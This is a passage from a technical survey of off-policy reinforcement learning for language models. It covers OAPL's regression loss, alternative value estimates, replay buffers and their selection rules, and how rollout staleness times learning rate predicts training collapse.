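| 1 | 0.357 | +0.643 | −0.357 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.260 | +0.740 | −0.260 | 1.08 | 0.97 |

If µ's true success rate on this prompt is 25%, the target policy's is 99.99% at β = 0.1, 48% at β = 1 and 27% at β = 10. V̂ approaches the best reward in the group as β shrinks, and the average reward, GRPO's baseline, as β grows.

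Apart from a constant factor, the loss updates the model along

[ rᵢ − V̂ − β log(π(yᵢ)/µ(yᵢ)) ] ∇log π(yᵢ)

When π equals µ, the log-ratio is zero and this is ordinary REINFORCE with V̂ as the baseline. The push on a response then weakens as its probability approaches the target, and reverses if the probability overshoots. At β = 1, the push on each failure starts at −0.357 and reaches zero once the failure is 70% as likely as it was under µ, whereas naive REINFORCE would keep pushing its probability down.

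Zhang shows that the exact gradient of the penalised objective contains the same expression multiplied by the importance ratio. Leaving out the ratio avoids the noise that makes importance weighting difficult on long text. In the earlier 1,000-token example, the ratio is about 21,000, but its logarithm is only about 10.

### Training between synchronisations

OAPL begins by giving the trainer and the sampler the same weights. The sampler then generates groups of responses and stores them in a buffer, while the trainer minimises the squared loss on responses from that buffer. After L updates, the system copies the trainer's weights to the sampler, empties the buffer and starts again.

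Emptying the buffer ensures that all responses come from a single µ, so that V̂ and the log-ratios refer to the same policy. OAPL takes µ's probabilities from the sampling software, so the loss also accounts for the numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software. An earlier method, A\*-PO, used the same loss with fresh responses and a fixed reference policy.

In their experiments, Ritter's team set β to 1 when calculating V̂ and to 0.001 in front of the log-ratio. The group of four then has the advantages in the middle row of the table, but the target log-ratios are +643 and −357. No policy can reach +643 for all successes, because they already have a quarter of the probability and can become at most four times as likely. If each response had its own logit, the best fit would put almost all the probability on the successes, in the same proportions as µ, which is the same policy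 that training on successes alone leads to.

The small penalty can still matter for long responses. A failure of 10,000 tokens reaches its target log-ratio of −357 when its tokens are on average only about 3.5% less likely than before. TOPR would have reduced its weight to almost zero long before that point, whereas OAPL's push weakens linearly as the log-ratio falls.

### Results in mathematics and coding

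For mathematics, Ritter's team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already wrote long solutions. OAPL synchronised the sampler with the trainer every 50 updates. The baseline was GRPO with importance sampling to correct for differences between the sampler and the trainer. Its sampler was at most one iteration old. Both methods generated eight responses per prompt, each of up to 16,384 tokens.

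OAPL was more accurate on all three sets of 2025 contest problems (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO), whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. Each score is the average of the best results from three runs. OAPL also remained stable with synchronisation only every 100 updates.

The team then measured pass@k for up to 256 attempts, and both methods improved on the starting model throughout. OAPL gained more than GRPO from extra attempts on every contest except BRUMO, where both exceeded 90% at 64 attempts. Entropy collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. Ritter and colleagues credit both the penalty and the infrequent synchronisation, but they changed the two together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

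The comparison shows that OAPL with stale rollouts can beat a standard form of GRPO with nearly fresh ones. The team did not test M2PO, TOPR or AsymRE, so the comparison does not show whether OAPL handles staleness better than those methods. The team tried four combinations of OAPL's two β values but did not tune the optimizer settings that OAPL and GRPO shared.

The coding experiment tested staleness more severely. The team started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a modified GRPO. They generated eight responses to every prompt in DeepCoder's training set, removed the prompts with no correct response, and trained on the rest for one pass, or about 400 updates. They then used the resulting model to generate new responses to 4,000 random prompts and trained on these for four passes.

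On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the OAPL model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder at every number of attempts tested. It was trained on about 200,000 responses, and DeepCoder on about 650,000. DeepCoder's early responses had a shorter length limit, but counting each of them as half a response still gives DeepCoder a total of about 580,000.

DeepCoder was a stronger baseline than plain GRPO because its training also used a higher upper clipping limit and special treatment of overlong responses. However, Ritter's team could not reproduce its published score of 60.6% and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. They also reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints on the same benchmark. The number of responses measures sampling, not total computation, and OAPL used some responses four times.

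*KARL* (2026) applied OAPL to a large mixture-of-experts model that answers questions by searching documents. The team generated a large set of rollouts, trained on it and repeated the process at most three times. They report that training was stable without using importance weights, discarding stale responses or treating the model's routing specially. They could also reuse each stored dataset to test different training settings, which on-policy training doesn't allow.

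### Other substitutes for the optimal value

Several related methods fit the same kind of equation but replace V* with something easier to calculate. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, used the group's average reward. Yao and colleagues show that the resulting loss is REINFORCE with the group baseline, plus a penalty on the squared log-ratio:

−(1/G) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) log π(yᵢ) + (β/2G) Σ [log(π(yᵢ)/µ(yᵢ))]²

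The average reward approximates V* well when β is large, but not when β is small. In the group of four at β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.25, while V* is 0.861. Using the average therefore makes the target probabilities add up to far more than one, so the model cannot match all of them. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy that minimises the loss in this case.

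For a prompt with a 25% success rate, their formula reduces the probability of each failed response to about 7% of its old value, while π* reduces it to 0.02%. The success rate rises to about 95%, compared with 99.99% under π*. Xu and colleagues prove that the approximation acts like a second penalty, which discourages large probability ratios and makes updates especially conservative when successes are rare. In their mathematics experiments, this loss outperformed standard GRPO and made training more stable.

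AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization) removes V* by comparing responses with each other. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives every response to a prompt the same adjusted reward, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). AGRO therefore minimises the variance of the adjusted rewards, using the average over the other responses in the group as each response's baseline. The responses can come from any policy that can produce the same set of responses as the reference model.

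*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares AGRO with a policy gradient that uses an ordinary KL penalty, in a small test with a separate probability for every response. Both were trained on samples from the reference model, and only AGRO converged to the best policy.

Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA) uses almost the same loss but derives it from a different theory, about training a model to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. TBA estimates V* as the average adjusted reward of the whole group, including the response in question. Several samplers fill a shared replay buffer while one trainer learns from it.

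In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (TBA), Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. TBA was nearly 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only baseline with comparable accuracy. TBA still benefited from recent data. On a summarisation task, its win rate was 0.67 when the trainer favoured recent responses 40% of the time, 0.82 at 50% and 0.80 at 60%.

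*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates V* once for each prompt, from 800 responses that the starting model writes before training. The paper tests this method on programming contests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Half of the training data came from stored correct solutions, some written by people or a larger model.

With ten attempts per problem, Soft Policy Optimization solved more problems than PPO, whose score declined somewhat during training. With one attempt, PPO scored higher, at 8.4% compared with 6.3% for Soft Policy Optimization. Soft Policy Optimization ran about 85% faster because it sent new weights to the samplers less often.

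Zhang's method, KLPO (KL-Regularized Policy Optimization), uses the average reward plus β KL(µ ‖ π) in place of V*. The two are equal when π reaches π*. The divergence over a whole response is hard to estimate from one sample, so Zhang works with individual tokens, where the trainer can calculate the divergence from the two policies' next-token probabilities. The token version has a slightly different target but needs only one rollout per prompt.

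| Method | Substitute for V* | Policy in the log-ratio | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAPL | log-average of exp(r/β) in the group | latest sampler | a group |
| Kimi's loss | average reward | latest sampler | a group |
| AGRO | average adjusted reward of the other responses | fixed reference | at least two |
| TBA | average adjusted reward of the group | fixed reference | at least two |
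| Soft Policy Optimization | estimate from 800 earlier responses | starting model | one, after the estimate |
| KLPO, token version | divergence between µ and π at each token | the sampler that wrote the response | one |

### Where the approach can fail

A model trained by regression cannot learn a solution that never appears in the data. If all the responses in an OAPL group are wrong, V̂ and all the advantages are zero, so the target is to keep each response's probability the same as under µ. GRPO ignores such a prompt, but OAPL uses it to pull the model back towards µ. Ritter's team avoided this in coding by removing unsolved prompts, and *KARL* filtered out prompts that the model always or never solved. Their results are therefore little evidence about learning to solve problems that the old policy could not.

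Even when µ can solve a prompt, a small group of samples may contain no successes. With a 5% success rate, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight, and V̂ is then zero. That estimate is too low by 0.70 at β = 0.1, but by only 0.08 at β = 1. The average reward is also zero in these groups, but its error is only 0.05 at any β because the expected reward is 0.05.

Better estimates do not remove the limit set by µ. If the correct answers have a total probability of one in a million under µ, their total probability under π* at β = 0.1 is still only about 2%.

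β also affects stability. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, prove that OAPL with a single β and a finite group generally sets its targets slightly too low, so the target probabilities add up to less than one. The model's probabilities must add up to one, and under a squared loss on log-probabilities, adding the missing probability to the most favoured responses increases the loss least. The best fit is therefore more extreme than π*.

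The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and groups of four samples. With a lag of 32 updates, OAPL became unstable at small values of β, and the model's entropy collapsed. OAPL was also unstable in tests with lags of up to 256 updates. Subtracting r̄ − β instead of V̂ from each reward kept training stable in all these tests. This change lowers the baseline below the group average, as AsymRE does, but keeps the penalty on the squared log-ratio.

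These runs used the same β for V̂ and the penalty, so they do not contradict the stable runs of Ritter and colleagues. With β = 0.001 in both places, the success in the group of four has an advantage of only 0.0014, while each failure has −0.9986, so failures account for almost all of the initial update. Sakhi and colleagues argue that the larger β that Ritter and colleagues use to estimate V* prevents this by moving V̂ closer to the average reward. The second β seems essential to OAPL's stability, although the closed-form derivation does not justify it.

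A large β has the opposite drawback, because the target stays close to µ until the next synchronisation. With a single β and exact values of V*, each complete round multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 1, a prompt with a 25% success rate reaches 48% after one round, 71% after two and 87% after three. More updates within a round cannot take the policy past that round's target, so a longer interval between synchronisations can slow learning even if training remains stable.

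With a fixed reference model, the target doesn't change, so the success rate in this example would stay at 48%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that updating the reference model would improve their results. They would then have to estimate V* again during training, because their 800 responses per prompt came only from the starting model.

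## Reusing rollouts from a replay buffer

OAPL keeps its stored rollouts only until the next synchronisation. A conventional replay buffer lasts throughout training, with new rollouts replacing the oldest, and the trainer can use each rollout several times before discarding it. Such buffers have been common in other areas of reinforcement learning for decades, but most people who train language models avoid them because they expect stale samples to lower performance.

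*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests that expectation. Charles Arnal and three others from the AsymRE team wrote it with Taco Cohen. They conclude that training only on fresh samples wastes compute when generating samples takes a lot of it.

### Moving processors from generation to training

In their system, W processors generate rollouts and T processors train the model. The rollouts go into a first-in-first-out buffer, where each new one displaces the oldest. For every update, the trainer draws a batch uniformly at random and leaves those rollouts in the buffer, so it can draw them again.

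Suppose training on one batch takes 1 unit of compute, and generating that batch takes m units. Without a buffer, every update needs a new batch, so each update takes 1 + m units in total. Keeping all the processors busy requires m generating processors for each training processor. With fewer, the training processors have to wait for rollouts.

With a buffer, the trainer can keep working on stored rollouts, and each update takes 1 + W/T units of compute. Moving processors from generation to training therefore reduces the compute per update, but it also means fewer new rollouts arrive per update, so the trainer uses each one more often, mT/W times on average. The table shows the effect for eight processors and m = 3.

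| Generating | Training | Cost per update | Average uses per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.33 | 9 |

The first two rows are splits from the team's experiments. Moving a single processor reduces the compute per update by a third. Each further move saves less, because training still takes 1 unit of compute per update, however often the trainer reuses its rollouts.

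The number of uses per rollout is an average. With random draws from a long buffer and an average of 1.8 uses, about one rollout in six leaves the buffer without being drawn.

The team describes the choice of buffer as a trade-off between compute, staleness and diversity. More reuse reduces the compute needed per update, but batches then contain fewer distinct rollouts. A longer buffer restores some of that diversity but contains older rollouts.

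### How much reuse is best

To find the best balance, the team analyses training as a search that follows a noisy gradient. Suppose R new rollouts arrive per update, the buffer holds N, and each batch contains B. Then x = N/R is the number of updates a rollout spends in the buffer, and y = B/R is the average number of times the trainer uses it. The analysis assumes that:

- the true gradient changes smoothly as the weights change;
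- the bias of a stale rollout's gradient is at most proportional to how far the weights have moved since the model wrote it;
- the variance of that gradient grows with the rollout's age;
- errors from different stored rollouts are correlated, because earlier rollouts shaped the policy that wrote later ones. In this section, ρ is the strength of that correlation, not an importance ratio.

When the learning rate is small, the compute needed to converge to a given precision is then proportional to

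σ²(x) · (m + y) · (1/y + 1/x + ρ)

The first factor is the average variance of the gradients in the buffer, which grows with staleness. The second is the compute used per new rollout, which is generated once and trained on y times. The third is larger when a batch contains less independent information.

For a fixed buffer length, multiplying out the last two factors gives a constant plus m/y + y(ρ + 1/x). The first of these terms falls with more reuse and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

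y* = √( m / (ρ + 1/x) )

With m = 5, x = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this gives √(5/0.2) = √25 = 5 uses per rollout. The table compares the compute needed at other levels of reuse, with one use set to 100%.

| Average uses per rollout | Compute needed, ρ = 0.1 | Compute needed, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 78% |
| 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 10 | 63% | 109% |

Most of the saving comes from the second and third uses. With weakly correlated samples, too much reuse is only slightly worse than the optimum, but with ρ = 0.5, using each rollout ten times takes more compute than using it once. The best number of uses per rollout grows with the square root of m, so it doubles if generation takes four times as much compute.

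The best buffer length depends on how quickly variance grows with age. In the example with ρ = 0.1, a length of 10 updates is best if doubling the length raises the variance by about 19%. If variance grows faster, a shorter buffer with less reuse is better.

The formula is more useful for showing which way to adjust the settings than for choosing exact values, because a trainer does not know ρ or σ²(x) in advance. It also leaves out bias because it assumes a very small learning rate. At ordinary learning rates, the convergence proof limits the product of the learning rate and the buffer length, so doubling the buffer length halves the largest learning rate the proof allows.

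### Results on MATH

The main experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH. With a well-chosen buffer, the model reached the same accuracy as it did without one, using up to about 40% less compute.

Replay saved compute because each update used less of it, although the model also learned slightly less from each one. In the 5-to-3 split above, replay saves compute as long as the model needs less than 1.5 times as many updates as it would without replay. The buffer also saved time when some responses took unusually long, because the trainer could continue with stored ones.

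Larger buffers made learning slower but more stable, and sometimes led to a higher peak accuracy. Without a buffer, accuracy often peaked and then collapsed. Replay delayed or prevented the collapse. A buffer supplies a mixture of new and moderately old rollouts, and the older ones soon leave, so these results are compatible with the evidence that stale samples cause collapse.

The team attributes this to the greater variety in batches that contain responses from several versions of the model. Slower learning might also explain some of the stability, as with the lower learning rate that VCPO's developers tried, but the higher peaks with replay suggest that replay does more than slow learning.

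The team also tried two changes to the basic method. The first replaced GRPO's loss with AsymRE, which lowers the baseline and drops the importance ratios. Learning curves were more stable with AsymRE at high levels of reuse, where old rollouts make GRPO's ratios very uneven.

For the second change, the team reserved part of the buffer for correct rollouts, and the model learned more efficiently. This fits the evidence that old failures do more damage than old successes. But reserving space also changes the balance between successes and failures, so the gain may not come only from removing harmful samples. The team calls the results of both changes early but promising.

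### The effect on variety

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* found that replay preserved the entropy of the model's output and improved pass@1, and pass@k for larger k even more. Reusing rollouts could plausibly have had the opposite effect, speeding up the loss of variety that reinforcement learning tends to cause.

For example, suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the model's use of the first rises steadily from 60% to 90% over the period the buffer covers. By the end, the second method appears in 10% of the solutions in a fresh batch but about 25% of those in a batch from the buffer, so training from the buffer gives the model more practice with the method it is using less often.

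Exact importance weights would cancel this benefit on average, but GRPO's token ratios correct only part of the difference between the policies. The incomplete correction that makes stale samples risky may therefore also produce some of the variety.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) provides a more controlled test. Its replay and control runs had the same starting model, prompts, number of updates and supply of fresh rollouts. The control runs also processed the stored solutions in the same way, but with the replay gradient set to zero. On average across five kinds of task, replay raised both pass@8 and solution diversity at all three model sizes.

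The size of the effect varied, and diversity hardly changed for a 1-billion-parameter model on graph problems. The replay runs also used more compute, because they trained on stored solutions as well as fresh ones. The experiment therefore shows that replay can broaden what a model learns from a given supply of fresh rollouts, but not that it does so with less compute.

### Replay in a larger system

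In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier replay study for its limited scale and for not optimising the whole training system. When they tested simple replay by filling a fixed fraction of each batch with samples from the previous step, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned more slowly and ended with worse performance.

The ReFlow training system limits reuse in three ways. Rollouts the trainer has already used can make up at most half of each batch, and their share falls when enough new ones are available. Each reused rollout has half the normal weight in the loss. The buffer discards rollouts more than one model version old.

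If half the batch is reused, these settings give the reused rollouts a third of the total weight. A short calculation shows why a reduced weight can help. Suppose the gradient from new rollouts has a variance of 1, and the gradient from reused ones has a variance of 1 and a squared bias of 1. If the reused gradient has weight a, the expected squared error is at most

(1 − a)² + 2a²

This is 1 without replay, 0.75 with equal weights, and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at a = ⅓. The calculation assumes that errors in the two gradients are uncorrelated, although the model has already trained on the reused rollouts. The correlation ρ in the earlier theory is meant to capture this kind of dependence.

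The team tested ReFlow on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using up to 128 GPUs, and compared it with one synchronous and two asynchronous systems.

| Task | Model size | Throughput compared with other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8B | 1.56 to 2.06 times |
| Mathematics | 14B | 1.32 to 1.63 times |
| Mathematics | 32B | 1.19 to 1.57 times |
| Coding over several turns | 4B to 14B | 1.07 to 1.92 times |
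| Mathematics with tools | 8B | 1.31 to 1.82 times |

Throughput here is the number of tokens the trainer processes per second, including reused tokens, so replay raises it even if the model learns nothing from them. Training reward over time is better evidence. An 8-billion-parameter mathematics model reached about the same reward as with the other systems, but substantially earlier, and a 4-billion-parameter coding model also improved faster.

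Replay accounts for only part of ReFlow's speed. ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training as demand changes, and adjusts how many responses each GPU generates at once. In a separate test, adjusting the number of responses alone increased generation speed by 10.4%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ReFlow's training GPUs were idle 15.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% in one of the asynchronous systems. Both replay and scheduling contribute to that difference.

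The trainer randomly chose which rollouts to reuse, so better selection cannot explain ReFlow's results. These results support the idea that limited reuse saves time, provided the rollouts are very recent.

### Choosing which rollouts to replay

Other replay methods try to find the most useful rollouts. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) separates two reasons why a stored group of responses might be a poor choice, both of which good selection has to check for. The group may still be informative but come from a policy too different from the current one, or it may be close to the current policy but leave little to learn.

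In other areas of reinforcement learning, *prioritised replay* draws samples with a higher priority more often. The priority estimates how informative a sample is, for example by the size of its reward or advantage. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that prioritised replay consistently made language models worse. A rollout that once had a high priority kept being chosen long after the model had changed.

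Their solution is to reduce the priority with age:

priority = original priority × exp(−age/τ)

Age is the number of updates since the model generated the rollout, and τ sets how fast the priority decays. After 2τ updates, the priority has fallen to about 14% of its original value, so a fresh rollout with 20% of that original value ranks higher.

Ma and colleagues base the exponential on an upper bound for the effective sample size, which as a fraction of the batch is at most exp(−KL(π ‖ µ)). They then assume that the divergence grows in proportion to the number of updates. The bound can be far above the actual value. In the earlier two-answer example, the effective sample size is 0.29 and the bound is 0.86.

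The team tested the method on eight tasks, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Compared with training on fresh rollouts only, the score was 46% higher on a question-answering task with search, 367% higher on the puzzle game Sokoban and 133% higher on FrozenLake, a navigation game with images. These gains are relative, so they can look large when the original score is low.

In each round, the trainer still generates new rollouts and makes an ordinary update on them, then makes extra updates on replayed ones. Replay gets more from each interaction with a game or search engine, which helps when those interactions are slow, but it also requires more training. Extra updates alone do not guarantee an improvement, as the failure of ordinary prioritised replay shows.

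Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, select by difficulty. Their method is called BAPO (Batch Adaptation Policy Optimization), but it has nothing to do with the BAPO that adjusts clipping limits. It builds each batch from three sources:

- new groups of responses that contain both successes and failures;
- prompts that the model used to fail, with new responses from the current policy, if its success rate has improved enough;
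- stored groups with a moderate success rate from the last three steps, which fill any remaining places.

The method improved on GRPO by an average of 12.5% across mathematics, arithmetic puzzles and geometry problems with diagrams. With it, the models also solved 40.7% of the problems they had consistently failed before training. But only the third source reuses old rollouts. The second reuses old prompts and generates new responses, so part of the gain may come from returning to difficult questions at a better time.

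#### Replaying successes from a finished run

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) take their stored rollouts from a model that has already completed training. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 400 steps, then used it to generate 64 answers to every question. They kept the correct answers to each question that had at least two. They then restarted training from the original model, adding two stored correct answers to every group of 16 fresh responses.

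| Benchmark | First run | With stored successes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0% | 82.2% |

On AIME 2024, the second run matched the first run's best accuracy after 135 steps instead of 380. The method added less than 5 seconds to each step, which typically takes about 160 seconds. But those figures leave out the first run and the 64 answers per question, so the method saves compute only if a trained model already exists.

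RLEP's gains are also weak evidence about training on stale samples. Its stored rollouts come from a better policy than the one being trained, so in this respect RLEP is closer to learning from a stronger model. An ordinary buffer contains rollouts from earlier, usually weaker versions of the policy being trained.

Stored successes are especially helpful on prompts that the current model always fails, because those prompts otherwise contribute nothing under GRPO. Adding two successes to 16 failures gives each success an advantage of about +2.83 and each failure one of about −0.35.

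Zhang and colleagues also tried replaying failures along with successes, but this brought no measurable improvement. They suggest that mistakes vary so much between models and stages of training that old mistakes rarely match those the current model would make.

#### Separating reuse from selection

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the two effects separately. Its buffer holds only correct responses to questions the model sometimes gets wrong. A question leaves the buffer when the model solves it in every attempt. Replay begins once the model solves more than 35% of a training batch.

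For half the questions in each batch, ExGRPO combines one stored successful response with seven new ones. It slightly favours questions with a success rate near 50%. For each question, it picks the stored response with the lowest entropy, the one where the current model is most certain about its next tokens.

The preference for low entropy is meant to avoid replaying correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Responses that a larger model judged to have sound reasoning had lower entropy on average. In earlier tests, replaying lucky successes compounded the bad reasoning, and the model learned to add unnecessary code to its mathematical solutions.

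The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No replay | 45.3% |
| ExGRPO, replay for 25% of questions | 46.4% |
| ExGRPO, replay for 50% of questions | 48.3% |
| ExGRPO, replay for 75% of questions | 44.8% |
| 50%, random questions and responses | 46.1% |
| 50%, highest-entropy responses | 46.0% |
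| 50%, without reshaped importance ratios | 41.2% |

Random replay gained 0.8 percentage points over training without replay, and selecting which samples to replay added another 2.2. These figures suggest that choosing better samples mattered more than reusing them. But random replay was also somewhat selective, because the buffer contained no failures and no questions the model had mastered.

The difference due to selection may also be partly noise, since the paper gives only one score for each setting. With eight responses per question, the standard rule makes questions with one success 93% as likely to be drawn as questions with four. Zhan and colleagues also tested a wider rule, which raises that figure to 97%. Such a small change should have little effect, yet average accuracy fell to 46.2%, almost the same as with random selection.

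At 75% replay, accuracy was slightly lower than with no replay. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the model trains too much on solutions it has already found.

Removing the reshaped importance ratio caused the largest drop. For replayed responses, ExGRPO replaces the ratio w in the objective with w/(w + 0.1). A replayed token whose probability has not changed then has only about 8% of its normal influence on the gradient. A token that has become ten times less likely has 25%, compared with 10% under the ordinary ratio. The change therefore weakens replay overall but gives more weight to tokens that have become much less likely.

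Without this reshaping, entropy fell sharply early in training, and final accuracy was 4.1 points lower than without replay. Replaying the model's most confident successes at full strength therefore reduced variety, whereas uniform replay preserved it in the MATH experiments. A buffer's effect on variety depends on which rollouts the trainer draws and how strongly it trains on them.

Replay also helped a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on fresh rollouts alone collapsed because the model rarely solved a problem. Replaying its few early successes kept training stable, but average math accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 6.1%.

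ExGRPO uses replay to improve the final model, while the uniform buffer and ReFlow use it mainly to reach a similar result with less generation. ExGRPO replaces one response in eight on half the questions, which reduces generation by only about 6%, and the average step on the 7-billion-parameter model still took 19% longer.

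## How much staleness training tolerates before it collapses

The amount of staleness that training tolerates varies widely across published experiments. Ritter and colleagues trained successfully with a lag of about 400 updates, while M2PO worked on rollouts 256 updates old in one system and collapsed at 12 in another. Part of this variation arises because lag is measured in number of updates, and some updates change the model more than others.

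### Early evidence on losses and model sizes

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, made one of the first systematic measurements of how much staleness training tolerates. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model wrote N minibatches of summaries, then the trainer made one update on each, so the last minibatch was N − 1 updates old when it was used. N ranged from 1 to 64, and every run made 256 updates, each on 512 summaries. A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model compared the results with human-written summaries.

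With PPO, the win rate fell as N rose, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. At a given distance from the starting model, fresh and stale runs had about the same win rate. Staleness therefore slowed PPO without worsening its trade-off between reward and drift.

PPO was the best method on fresh samples, but both it and RLOO, a version of REINFORCE, lost much of their advantage on stale ones. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of newly written responses, tolerated staleness best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. The team suggests that this benefit comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one. Seeing two responses was not enough, since imitating the better one in each pair did not work nearly as well on stale samples.

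Larger policies also tolerated more staleness under online DPO. A 2.8-billion-parameter model finished close to its best result even at N = 64, while a 410-million-parameter model fell well short at N = 16 and N = 32. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect.

The team then built an asynchronous system with a lag of one update. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot reached a 57.2% win rate, the same as with synchronous training, in 38% less time. On grade-school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% in 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes for synchronous training. The paper calls these runs 38% and 68% faster, but the first figure is time saved and the second is the increase in speed. The mathematics run took 41% less time.

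Later work showed that policy gradients can tolerate much more lag with suitable corrections. In *Stable Asynchrony*, for example, VCPO remained stable at a lag of 128 updates. Later work also showed that a lag tolerable at one learning rate can cause collapse at another.

### Lag multiplied by the learning rate

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the lag and the learning rate. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, using ordinary GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 prompts. The sampler received new weights every S updates, so the lag rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0.

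The table shows the number of updates before the reward suddenly collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

| Learning rate η | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Collapse depended on Sη, the product of the refresh interval S and the learning rate η. Every run with Sη of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Further runs with the larger model narrowed the limit to between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the refresh interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

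Above the limit, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate:

t ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η

With S = 16 and η = 4 × 10⁻⁷, a combination the team did not test, the product Sη is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the run should collapse after about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / (4 × 10⁻⁷) = 80 updates. Halving the learning rate lowers the product to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still too high, and only delays the collapse to about update 160. Someone who stopped training at update 100 would wrongly conclude that the lower rate had prevented the collapse. At η = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ the product is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the run should be stable.

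The agreement in the table is exact partly because the collapse times were measured coarsely. The team detected collapse from the reward of each new sampler version, so with S = 32 they could time it only to within 32 updates. The Llama runs are consistent with any constant between about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Repeating the larger model's S = 32 runs with two other random seeds gave the same collapse times.

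An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on different problems with S = 16, lasted twice as long at each learning rate that led to collapse. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, it remained stable for about 800 updates. The difference could come from the model or the data. The two Llama models, which were trained on the same data, had the same limits despite a threefold difference in size, so these results do not confirm the finding by Noukhovitch and colleagues, who used a different loss, that larger models tolerate more lag.

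### How drift could lead to collapse

Song and colleagues explain both patterns by how far the model moves between refreshes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error in a stale update is at most proportional to that distance, and therefore to the lag times the learning rate. The error can cause lasting drift if it points in the direction the model is already moving.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can have this effect. Suppose the success rate on a prompt has risen from 10% to 20% since the last refresh. The rewards in the old rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.3, while those in fresh rollouts would have 0.4. Dividing by 0.3 makes the update a third larger than it should be, which pushes the model further in the same direction. The effect reverses above a success rate of 50%. After a rise from 80% to 90%, for example, the stale update is a quarter too small. This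 calculation assumes large groups and exact importance weights. Other parts of GRPO, such as clipping, can counteract the drift.

The optimizer could explain why the collapse time does not depend on S. The team used AdamW, which divides the step for each weight by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. Once the gradients consistently point the same way, making them larger hardly lengthens the steps. The model then moves at a nearly constant speed, set by the learning rate. If R is the distance at which the old rollouts stop being a reliable guide, and v is the distance covered per unit of learning rate, collapse comes after

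t = R / (vη)

A larger S may start the drift, but it no longer changes how fast the drift happens. The team did not measure the drift directly or try another optimizer, so this part of the explanation remains untested.

They measured whether successive gradients pointed the same way, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means close agreement, and one near 0 means almost none. At high learning rates, the cosine stayed elevated through much of each collapsing run. Close to the stability limit, with S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, it fell to about 0.05 and rose again only shortly before the collapse. Stable runs could also have a high cosine at the start, so the cosine alone doesn't establish whether a run will collapse.

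The cosine may also fail to detect the drift because of how AdamW scales its steps. The weights with the noisiest gradients dominate the cosine, but AdamW can take equally large steps on weights with very small gradients. For example, if a group of weights accounts for a millionth of the total gradient noise and its signal is ten times its own noise, AdamW would move these weights steadily in one direction, yet they would contribute only about 10⁻⁶ × 10² = 0.0001 to the cosine. Comparing AdamW's actual steps would be a more direct test.

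### Lag in large training runs

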